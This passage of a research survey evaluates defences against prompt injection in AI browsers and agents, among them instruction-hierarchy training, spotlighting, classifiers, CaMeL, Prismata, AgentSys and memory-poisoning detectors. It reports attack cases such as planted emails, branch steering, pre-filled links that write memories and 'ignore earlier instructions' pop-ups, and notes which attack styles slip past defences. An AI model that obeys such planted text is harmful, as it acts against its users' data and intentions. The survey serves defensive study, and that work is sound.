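None of the five papers tests a pre-filled prompt. The nearest evidence is a side check by Pulipaka and colleagues, which found that instructions against saving anything from outside content did not stop models from saving what users directly asked them to save. A memory command in a promotional link's pre-filled prompt would arrive as a direct user request, so assistants might store it more often than the same command on a web page. Like any other saved note, it would then come up mainly when relevant, in this case when the user asks about something the company sells.

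## Tests of defences that detect or resist injected text

Developers can make a model less likely to follow planted text by training it or by marking outside text as untrusted, and they can scan incoming text with a separate program. Most tests of these defences cover a single session. Dash and colleagues found that detectors do worse on memory payloads that contain no obvious command.

### Training a model to rank instructions

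Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI trained a model to follow the Model Spec's ranking of messages, from system messages down to tool results. They treat each role's instructions as a set of acceptable answers. B₀ contains every possible answer, and Cᵢ contains the answers that satisfy role i, counting from the top. The model works its way down:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

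A model should therefore follow a lower-priority instruction only if it is compatible with every instruction above it. The kettle line is compatible with the user's request, so a model trained mainly on instructions that openly conflict may have had little training in rejecting text like it.

Each training exercise has a high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checks the answer. An attacker model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the model in training break the instruction, tries it on that model and revises it. The model in training receives a reward if its answer passes the check. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, because a model could otherwise do well by refusing everything.

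Training raised the share of attacks that GPT-5-Mini resisted in OpenAI's internal test of injection against agents from 44% to 100%. That test used a fixed set of attacks. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, the model's score rose only from 88% to 91%. OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after, but these tasks were of the same types as the training exercises and did not test web browsing.

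The training made the model only slightly less useful. Its science and maths scores hardly changed, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model in chat fell from 71% to 66%. When Guo and colleagues left out the exercises with harmless requests, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar contest for a browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train a language model to attack Atlas. The attacker proposes a planted text, and a simulator returns everything the agent would do in response, including reasoning that outsiders can't see. The attacker can revise its text several times before finalising it. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeeded.

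In one attack found this way, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox made the agent send the chief executive a resignation letter instead. By 22 December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a newly trained model. It published no success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. Six months later, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that LayerX had made Atlas, Comet and other AI browsers bypass their guardrails.

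Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web content containing injections and rewards the model for recognising and refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, with no other safeguards, attacks in the company's current browser test succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. The models also differ in many other ways, so this training may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic gives no figure for any resulting loss of usefulness.

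*SecPO* (2026), another study of adversarial training, reports that the attacks that still worked after training tended to look like part of the user's task. In one, a project's README listed extra, insecure code as a requirement for the tests to pass, and the agent wrote that code while also doing what the user had asked.

### Marking outside text as untrusted

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. In the version that *RAISED* (2026) describes, the application wraps every tool result in « and ». The system prompt explains the marks and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. Other versions also change the text, for example by replacing the spaces with a short random string. Spotlighting needs no training and no second model, but the application has to know which text came from outside, and it usually doesn't know this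 for a pre-filled prompt.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested spotlighting on three open-weight models. The attack success rate was above 20% without a defence and remained above 10% with spotlighting. Spotlighting and a related method, which repeats the user's request after each tool result, raised performance on ordinary tasks by 10–13% on two models and lowered it by 3–7% on the third.

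*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal argument that marking alone can't guarantee security. If different texts remain different after marking, the marking preserves their information, so for any model that obeys an unmarked instruction, there could be another that obeys the marked version in the same way. The security of spotlighting therefore depends on whether the model ignores marked instructions.

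### Classifiers that scan what comes in

A classifier is a program, usually a smaller model, that labels text as harmless or suspicious. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors in a public contest with a simulated email assistant. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get the assistant to send a message its user hadn't requested. They knew which defences they faced and could revise their emails after each failure.

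The organisers set the classifiers to flag less than 5% of harmless test messages. The text classifiers caught 60–68% of attacks, while a large language model that judged each email caught 99.4%. Getting an attack past the language model took five to six times as many attempts. Attacks are hard for the text classifiers to detect partly because normal emails also contain instructions. One successful attack read like a note from a stressed colleague who needed a confirmation sent.

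The contest assistant ran on two older models, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini. The organisers later replayed attacks from the contest on other models. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. In earlier benchmarks, attacks on SecAlign had succeeded less than 5% of the time.

A false-alarm rate that seems tolerable for email could be unworkable on the web. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of pages would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million pages, and a rate of 0.1% would still produce 1,000. If a browser agent skipped all flagged pages, nearly all the pages it skipped would be harmless.

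Anthropic's classifiers partly avoid this problem because they don't simply block a page. When one detects a likely injection, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user. Google's classifier for Chrome examines every page the agent sees and prevents actions based on content it classifies as a deliberate attack. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, acknowledges that the classifier can't flag everything. Chrome also uses spotlighting, and Google trains Gemini on known attacks. Neither company's account gives a false-alarm rate, and Google's gives no attack success rates either.

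Anthropic has published results for its browser agent since the first pilot in 2025:

| Test | Model | Attack success without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Attacks from professional testers, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the best safeguards of November 2025 |
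| Attacks from professional testers, 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with current classifiers and a check on each action |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show that in November 2025 the safeguards stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but against the newer attacks, the best safeguards from that time stopped about one in twenty. The tests also differ in how much the model reasoned and in how Anthropic graded the results, but a gap this large suggests that the classifiers had mostly learned to recognise the kinds of attack in the first test.

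The result of zero for Opus 5 might likewise not hold if attackers change their methods. It also reflects two classifiers working together. One scans incoming text, and the other compares each action with the user's request and blocks the action if they don't match. The combined result doesn't show how much the scanning contributed.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences in October 2025. Three relied on prompting, including spotlighting, three relied on training, and four were classifiers. The other two used something the attacker wasn't supposed to know, such as a hidden word that the model should be able to repeat if nothing has diverted it. One of the prompting defences and one of the training defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks.

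Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The rate against Meta SecAlign went from 2% to 96%. The researchers also ran a set of defences on the same agent tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Median tries before the first success |
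|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

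PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks with PIGuard as without it. Spotlighting did not reduce task completion on this model, but it stopped almost no attacks. It worked better on GPT-5 Mini, where adaptive attacks succeeded in 47% of scenarios with spotlighting and 75% without it.

These rates are per scenario, with up to 800 tries in each, so they don't predict how often an ordinary web page would affect an assistant. The attackers also had advantages that an outsider might lack, such as access to the classifiers' confidence scores. The researchers tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, and deliberately didn't consider the resources required. Their result is strong evidence that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is a poor measure of a defence's security.

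The study is weaker evidence against the training that OpenAI now uses, because the trained defences it tested had learned from attacks prepared in advance. The researchers note that in image recognition, training only gave meaningful protection when new attacks were generated as the model learned. OpenAI's training for Atlas and in *IH-Challenge* is closer to that method. The researchers also excluded defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the design of those defences would have blocked the study's attacks in most scenarios.

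Newer models seem harder to break. In one experiment, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, with its product defences, on the same 80 scenarios as the 2025 study. An adaptive attacker succeeded in six of them within 25 tries. In the 2025 study, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro had succeeded in half the scenarios within about 13 tries. The attackers were different, so part of the gap may come from a weaker attack in the 2026 paper. In that paper's main experiment, 34% of attacks still succeeded against the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, when the attacker could use its full budget.

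### Whether layers raise the attacker's cost

Google and OpenAI both argue that combining several defences can make attacks difficult and resource-intensive, even if none of the defences is secure alone. The evidence supports this, but attackers often need only modestly more resources.

In *SecPO*, adversarial training raised the average number of tries needed for a successful attack from 109 to 227, and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90. The median cost rose from $2.56 to $13.20. These figures leave out attacks that never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the protection, but $13 would still hardly deter an attacker who hoped to steal the money in a bank account.

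Limiting an attacker's budget lowers the success rate. Against Gemini 4 Argon, 13% of attacks succeeded when the attacker had 150 tries, compared with 34% at full budget. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a steeper rise on a Gray Swan test of especially strong attacks, from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

Adding a layer can also lower the attackers' success rate. When OpenAI added a second model to check the trained model's answers, the share of tasks on which its paid attackers succeeded fell from 11.7% to 7.1%. Other additions, such as repeating the higher-ranking instruction, helped the untrained model but gave the trained one little protection and made it less capable, and some also made it less robust.

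*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how serious the leaks were when an automated attacker tried to extract protected information. Defences that relied on the model's own behaviour each allowed leaks with a severity of 0.9 or higher. When they were used together, the most severe leak in 5,000 attacks was 0.10. One defence's leak rate rose from 0.4% after 25 rounds to 3.8% after 277, so a short test would have understated the rate about tenfold.

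A defence that forces an attacker to make more tries helps more if the attacker has to repeat them for each victim. The kettle promoter could refine a line on their own account, using the same assistant that visitors use, and then publish it once. The extra tries would be a much bigger obstacle for an attacker who needs a different text for each company's private agent and can't practise on a copy. Extra tries also give defenders more chances to notice the attack. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need to refine the attack.

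### What vendors and the NCSC concede

When Anthropic reported the 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said that even about 1% was a meaningful risk and that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection". On 8 December, Parker wrote that exposure to web content makes Chrome's planning model "inherently vulnerable" to indirect injection. The same day, the NCSC published David C's judgement that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

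OpenAI wrote in its 22 December account of the Atlas attacker that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the nature of the problem makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". It still hopes that users will eventually be able to trust its agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security.

Anthropic has not claimed a complete fix, despite the better results of 2026. In announcing the general release of Claude in Chrome, it reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 with all safeguards on, but called prompt injection "a moving target". Its help page warns that browser use "still carries inherent risks". The Decoder's headline was more optimistic, saying Opus 5 "may have solved" injection in browsers.

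These statements are expert judgements, not proof that a fix is impossible. The companies have a reason to make them, since a warning lowers expectations and may limit blame after an attack, but they have at least as strong a reason to promise customers safety. The NCSC sells no browser agent. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their products reduce the risk.

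## Tests of defences that limit what injected text can do

Attackers who revise their texts can get past most of the training and scanning meant to stop planted instructions. Developers can therefore also plan for a model sometimes following these instructions by limiting what it can do. Because such limits can also stop an agent from doing what the user asked, tests have to count completed user tasks as well as successful attacks.

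### CaMeL and the fixed plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which uses two language models. One plans the task and never sees outside text, and the other reads outside text but cannot use tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and passes data between the models.

Suppose a user asks for the name of the quietest kettle on the comparison page and wants it emailed to their sister Anna. CaMeL would handle the task roughly like this:

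1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the page, extracts the name of the quietest kettle, looks up Anna's address in the user's contacts and sends her the name.
2. The interpreter fetches the page and gives its text to the second model with a question about noise. The second model answers with a name.
3. The interpreter stores the name with a label showing that it came from a web page. Anything computed from the name gets the same label.
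4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. One rule might allow text from a web page in the body of an email but not in the recipient's address.
5. If the call passes, the interpreter sends the email.

Suppose the page also contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The instruction may fool the second model, but that model has no email tool, and the plan has no step for forwarding the statements. The attack fails however the instruction is worded, which no classifier or training method can guarantee.

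Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this guarantee control flow integrity. The planner alone determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. The guarantee does not cover the data that passes through those steps. If a hidden line makes the second model name the Alder, Anna receives the wrong name in an otherwise correct email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can change the email's contents but can't add a step to the plan.

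CaMeL's labels and rules can stop some harmful uses of data, such as sending private text to an address found on a web page, but they can't determine whether a summary is true. A user who only wants a summary of the kettle page therefore gains little from a fixed plan, because the worst the page can do is slant the summary.

The guarantee also depends on the request coming from the user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* notes that most such designs still allow injections in the user's prompt, for example when someone pastes in text from an attacker's website. A pre-filled prompt creates the same problem, because the planner would base its plan on text the user didn't write.

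*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* formally proves that an agent is secure under a simpler restriction, in which it permanently loses every tool an injection could call as soon as it first reads untrusted text. Secure here means that the agent leaks nothing beyond what would leak from an imaginary agent that runs the same plan under the same controls but never obeys outside text. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the attacker can't observe the timing of messages.

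If the agent reads a hostile email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, an injected instruction can take effect before that ability is removed. But if the agent loses its email tool as soon as it reads a message, it can't reply. An agent whose every call is blocked would also meet the formal standard, so the proof doesn't show that an agent meeting it is useful.

### Websites and plans with branches

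Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Because the planner can't see the website, it writes a program with branches for whatever might appear there, such as a cookie banner or a login page. At each step, the second model identifies what is on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo, where tools have names and fixed formats. Foerster and colleagues tested the separation on 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. The agent completed 28% on the first attempt, and 57% when the researchers generated five plans per task and counted the task as done if any of them worked. The paper's headline figure is 57%, but a user would get that rate only if something could reliably pick the right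 plan.

Attackers can also exploit the branches in a plan. If a plan includes a step to close cookie banners, an advertisement can imitate a banner, and the agent will click it and land on the attacker's site. This attack, called branch steering, adds no instruction and stays within the approved plan. Foerster and colleagues tried to catch it by comparing the screen with the page's code and by asking a second vision model, but some attacks got past each check.

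*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this weakness. Separating the planning model from the reading model gave almost no protection against these attacks on its own, since they succeeded in 89.5% of cases, compared with 94.4% against a standard agent.

Their remedy, COBRA, sets limits on each branch before the agent sees any page. The limits cover which sites the branch may contact and, if the user has approved a description of the site, which operations it may perform and what values it may submit. A separate program checks every outgoing web request against these limits. If a bank transfer needs an account number that neither the user nor an approved source has supplied, COBRA asks the user instead of taking it from the page.

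None of the benchmark's 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the task performance of the two-model agent without branch limits. But Zingrillo and colleagues designed the benchmark around COBRA's components and counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force. The result is therefore good evidence that COBRA enforces its limits and weaker evidence that the limits are strict enough, because a harmful action they permitted would not have counted as a successful attack.

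### Prismata and the structure of a page

Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prismata* why rules written for named tools don't carry over to websites. A tool called "send email" has an obvious effect, whereas a click might buy a kettle, post a review or reset a password. To judge the click, a defence has to examine the page, which may contain the attacker's text. Prismata uses the page's structure to limit how much of that text the defence reads.

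The parts of a web page are nested, so a "buy" button may be inside a product box in the main section of the page. For each button, link and form field, Prismata gives a language model the user's task and the chain of parts that contain that element. The model decides whether the task requires the element. A hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision because it isn't in the model's input.

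Another step works down from the top of the page and labels each part as written by the site's developer, a user, a marketplace seller or an outside advertiser. A heading such as "Reviews" lets the model label everything beneath it as users' text before reading that text. No part can receive more trust than the part around it. An ordinary program then removes what the task doesn't need, makes other passages read-only, and rejects any click the labels don't permit.

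The method works only if attackers' text rarely surrounds a button. Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 places on real pages where outsiders had supplied content. Only 1.2% contained something an agent could click or fill in. In 94 of those, about 0.1% of the total, no heading or similar clue came before it. Language models did most of the labelling, so the figures are estimates.

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata with an agent running GPT-5.4 mini on WebArena, a set of working websites that includes a shop and a forum. The attacks were pop-ups with planted text.

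| Attack | Attack success without Prismata | With Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Offer of a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False notice that the task is complete | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

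An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked on or filled in the planted content, which is much easier to achieve than stealing data. This partly explains the high attack success rates without Prismata. In ordinary use, Prismata lowered the agent's task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

Evidence on determined attackers is limited. No attacks adapted to Prismata succeeded, but the test had only 20 tasks for each type of attack, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Villa and colleagues also ran WASP, but only one attack in 21 succeeded against the undefended agent, so there was little for Prismata to prevent.

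Prismata is meant for honest websites where outsiders have planted text. But site operators had planted most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and Prismata would treat their text as the developer's. It could still disable buttons that the task doesn't need, but it would probably leave the line at the bottom of the kettle page in place. It also can't protect against fake reviews when the user has asked for the best-reviewed product, because the agent has to read the reviews. Villa and colleagues consider fake reviews a matter for the site's moderators. They tested only text, so an agent that looks at images would need further protection.

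### AgentSys and the main agent's context

In AgentSys, Wen and colleagues keep outside text away from the model that makes the main decisions. Before this main agent calls a tool, it must list the information it wants, such as a kettle's name and its noise level in decibels. A temporary second agent, called a worker, reads the page and returns only those items. The system then discards the worker's context, so an injected line can't stay in the main agent's context for the rest of the task.

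A worker may need more tools to find an answer. If it tries to use one that could change something, another model checks the request. The checker receives the user's task and a list of earlier tool calls, but none of the outside text. If it rejects the request, AgentSys deletes anything in the page that looks like an instruction and lets the worker try again.

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with other restrictive designs on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini throughout:

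| Design | How it restricts the agent | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | It doesn't | 63.5% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| IsolateGPT | Keeps applications in separate containers | 6.3% | 0% | Not reported |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance | 30.0% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules | 63.4% | 7.2% | 2.60 million |
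| DRIFT | Plans in advance but can approve changes | 58.5% | 1.3% | 2.37 million |
| AgentSys | Isolates outside text in workers | 64.4% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

CaMeL let no attack through but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. It might complete more tasks today, because it needs a model that can write a whole program in advance, and this test used GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small. Foerster and colleagues found that the planner's quality largely determined how many tasks their version completed. Wen and colleagues also ran the rival systems themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

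Most of AgentSys's security comes from the isolation. Without the checker and the deletion step, the attack success rate was 2.2%, but the agent completed only 56.1% of its tasks. Wen and colleagues also attacked the remaining channel, the worker's answer. A handwritten attack that asked the worker to add an extra item raised the success rate from 0.8% to 1.4%, and an automated attacker raised it to 2.1%. In the banking tasks, the automated attacker succeeded 6.9% of the time.

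Such attacks are possible because the main agent accepts any correctly formatted answer, even if it contains more than the agent asked for. Text in the answer can also carry an instruction, or simply a false claim that the Alder is the quietest. So although AgentSys greatly restricts what can reach the main agent, it does not give CaMeL's guarantee about which actions can follow.

### The Rule of Two and limits on sites

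Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

A person or another reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three properties. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers actions that leak no data, such as deleting a file.

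In one of Meta's examples, a research assistant may read any website and fill in forms, but it runs in a browser with no logged-in accounts. In another, a travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's details, so it must ask before booking and may not visit web addresses it has built itself. An agent can also change its permissions during a session, for instance by giving up outside communication before it opens company files.

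Applying the rule to each session separately could miss a planted memory. An assistant might read a hostile page in a session with no private data, save a note, and load that note in a later session with the user's mailbox open. To catch this, a developer would have to count the note as untrustworthy input in the later session.

Meta presents the rule as a way to reduce the most serious harm and says it doesn't address misinformation in an answer. Meta gives worked examples but no measurements of how many attacks the rule would stop or how many useful tasks it would prevent.

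Developers can also restrict an agent to a list of approved sites. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, lets them choose which domains it may contact and which kinds of request it may send. Such a list would stop an agent from sending data to a server the attacker owns. It works less well when an approved site lets strangers post, because an attacker can then use that site both to plant the injection and to receive the stolen data, as Brave did with Reddit in its attack on Comet. Villa and colleagues make the same objection to rules based only on domains.

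### Confirmation before an action

Asking for confirmation lets the user stop an action that the model has wrongly chosen. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that the value of confirmation depends on what the user approves. In one example, Alice approves a reply to an email, and the system treats this as permission for the agent's next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction uses that permission to send her private data, and the system then blocks the reply she approved. If her approval covers only that exact reply, the injected message fails unless it is identical.

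Users may also approve every request. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as one way its rule can fail. AINews says frequent false alarms can similarly train people to click through link warnings. Neither source reports how often this happens. If users approved nine out of ten harmful requests, confirmation would stop only a tenth of the attacks that reached that step.

Confirmation also can't correct a false belief the user already got from the assistant. A user who reads that the Alder is the best kettle will probably approve its purchase, since the merchant, item and price are all as expected.

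As an automatic alternative, Anthropic checks each browser action against the user's request, but it has published results only for this check combined with its scanning of incoming text.

### Link checks and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard against links and images whose addresses carry private data to an outside server.

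According to the company Gend, before the assistant loads a link, OpenAI checks whether the exact address is already in an index of public web pages that it builds separately from users' conversations. If the address is in the index, the assistant may load it automatically. If not, the user may see a warning that the link could include information from the conversation. An address that an attacker has just filled with someone's bank details is very unlikely to be in the index. The check doesn't depend on a model judging whether a site looks trustworthy, but it also doesn't test whether the page is truthful or free of injections. Some data may still leak, because the choice between several public addresses can itself reveal something.

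OpenAI describes a similar mechanism, Safe Url, which detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the assistant look for another way to do the task. OpenAI applied it to page visits in Atlas and to searches in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations. Showing users the data itself should help them more than a general warning, because they can recognise their own details, such as an account number.

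OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, which turns off live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services, and file downloads. ChatGPT can still read saved copies of web pages, but its browsing sends no requests outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI introduced the mode for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. The company says most users do not need it.

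Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving. It wouldn't stop a slanted summary, because the saved copy of the kettle page would still include the planted line. Memory is not on OpenAI's list of features the mode disables. A workplace administrator can also weaken the mode by allowing particular apps to keep working.

Willison approves of the approach because its restrictions are fixed and don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could fool. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. That seems right, since OpenAI would otherwise have little reason to offer a stricter mode to people at higher risk.

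OpenAI's announcement contains no test results. An attack success rate is less necessary for a switched-off feature than for a classifier, but outsiders could usefully test whether any route remains open, as Rehberger did when he found one in ChatGPT's Mac app.

### What the restrictions cost

The strictest designs work poorly when the user wants the agent to follow instructions on a page. If someone asks a coding assistant to carry out the set-up steps in a README, the planner can't know the steps because it isn't allowed to read the file. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and Fides, a related Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. The user could read the file and approve a list of steps, but that would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

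AgentSys handles such tasks more flexibly because a worker can request tools that nobody planned for. The checker must then judge whether each request fits what the user asked. It never receives the attacker's page, but it is still a language model and can make mistakes. Much of the trade-off between security and usefulness lies in the choice between a fixed plan, which gives a guarantee but is less flexible, and a model that approves new steps, which gives only a low measured error rate.

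The defences increase token use by widely varying amounts. On AgentDojo, CaMeL used about seven times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and AgentSys used about four times as many. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, their version of CaMeL used 1.9 times as many, and their version of Fides used nearly 30 times as many because Fides calls the planner again at every step with the full history.

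Prismata raised the cost of a run of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62. The increase would have been much larger if Villa and colleagues had not reused labels and other results from similar pages. The total time spent on language model requests rose about two and a half times. Some of those requests can run at the same time, so the user's wait would probably grow by less, but a delay on every new page could still lead people to turn the protection off.

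## Defences for pre-filled prompts and memory writes

CaMeL and similar designs assume that the user wrote the request, which isn't true of a pre-filled prompt. The product can still treat such a message differently, because it copies the text from the link's address into the input box itself and can therefore distinguish it from text the user typed.

### What a product can do with a link

A product could use this knowledge in four ways:

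- Never send the prompt until the user presses enter.
- Show all of it as plain text, including any tags or characters that would normally be invisible.
- Label the message, for both the user and the model, as text from a link.
- Block it from memory and connected accounts until the user confirms.

Only the first measure, waiting for the user to send a pre-filled prompt, seems to be common. Claude's website and Copilot Personal do this, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT still sends such prompts automatically. The second measure, showing the user the whole prompt, matters because attackers can hide part of it, as they did in the Claudy Day attack.

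None of the accounts of link attacks describes a product that labels prompts from links or keeps them away from memory. There also seem to be no published trials of any of the four measures, so it is unclear how many people would read a long prompt before pressing enter, or notice a label.

With a label, the assistant may still answer the prompt, but the application could block any attempt to save a note, read a mailbox or send data. Making the model ignore the message entirely would also break useful links, such as a teacher's link to a practice question. Suppose a visitor clicks the kettle site's summary button. They get the summary, then see a box offering to save "the kettle site is a trusted source", with the link shown as the origin. They will probably decline, because they only wanted a summary. They would be more likely to miss the same words in the middle of a prompt they were about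 to send.

The same block would have interrupted CometJacking, Reprompt and CoSnitch, which all read the user's memory or a connected account. It would also interrupt some legitimate links, such as a link on a company's help page that searches an employee's documents.

Microsoft lists "content separation" among Copilot's safeguards, meaning that Copilot distinguishes the user's instructions from outside material. This helps against a promotional link only if Copilot treats the link's pre-filled prompt as outside material, which Microsoft doesn't specify.

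### Searching for suspicious links

Organisations can also look for the links themselves. Microsoft published three search queries for customers of its Defender security products, covering links in emails, links in Teams messages and links that employees clicked. The queries work in the same way:

1. They select addresses whose domain contains the name of an assistant or its maker, such as "copilot", "claude" or "openai".
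2. They extract and decode the text of the prompt.
3. They report the link if the text contains any of seven words: remember, memory, trusted, authoritative, future, citation or cite.

All six summary prompts that Microsoft published as examples would match, but this is a weak test because Microsoft probably found them by searching for much the same words. A promoter who has read the list can avoid a match, for instance by describing the company as the user's usual choice.

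Harmless links would match too, because a single word is enough. The queries would flag a librarian's link that asks how to cite a newspaper article, and a language teacher's link that asks for ten sentences in the future tense. Microsoft gives no figures for false matches. Requiring two of the words would exclude both links, but would also miss the published prompt that stores a company's marketing copy, because that prompt contains only one of them, "remember".

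A match shows that someone received or clicked a link, but not that the assistant saved anything, so the security team still has to check that person's stored memories. The sample queries cover one week and can go back 30 days, but a planted note may last for months.

### Detectors and the base rate

Dash and colleagues, who ran four injection detectors on their memory attacks, also retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning.

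| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Strong-signal caught | Weak-signal caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
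| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |

The best performer was PromptArmor, a published method that uses a large language model as the detector (not the company behind FrontierBreach). Adapting it to memory poisoning made it slightly worse, and Dash and colleagues infer that the weakness is structural and not due to training data.

Retraining had more mixed effects on the other detectors. It more than doubled the share of weak-signal payloads that PIGuard caught, but also gave it 16 times as many false alarms. It cut CommandSans's false alarm rate from 45% to under 9%. Training data therefore matters to some extent, but no retrained detector did better overall than the original PromptArmor, and none caught even half of the weak-signal payloads.

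These rates would be hard to live with on the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million. In a million pages, a detector with PromptArmor's rates would catch

8 × 0.6767 ≈ 5

injected pages and wrongly flag

999,992 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

harmless ones. Only about one warning in 1,850 would be correct.

This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different datasets. The injected pages mostly contained crude commands aimed at scrapers, which PromptArmor might catch more often than it does on average. The harmless inputs in the test were also not a sample of the web. But even a detector that missed nothing would catch only eight pages, so the false-alarm rate matters far more here than the catch rate.

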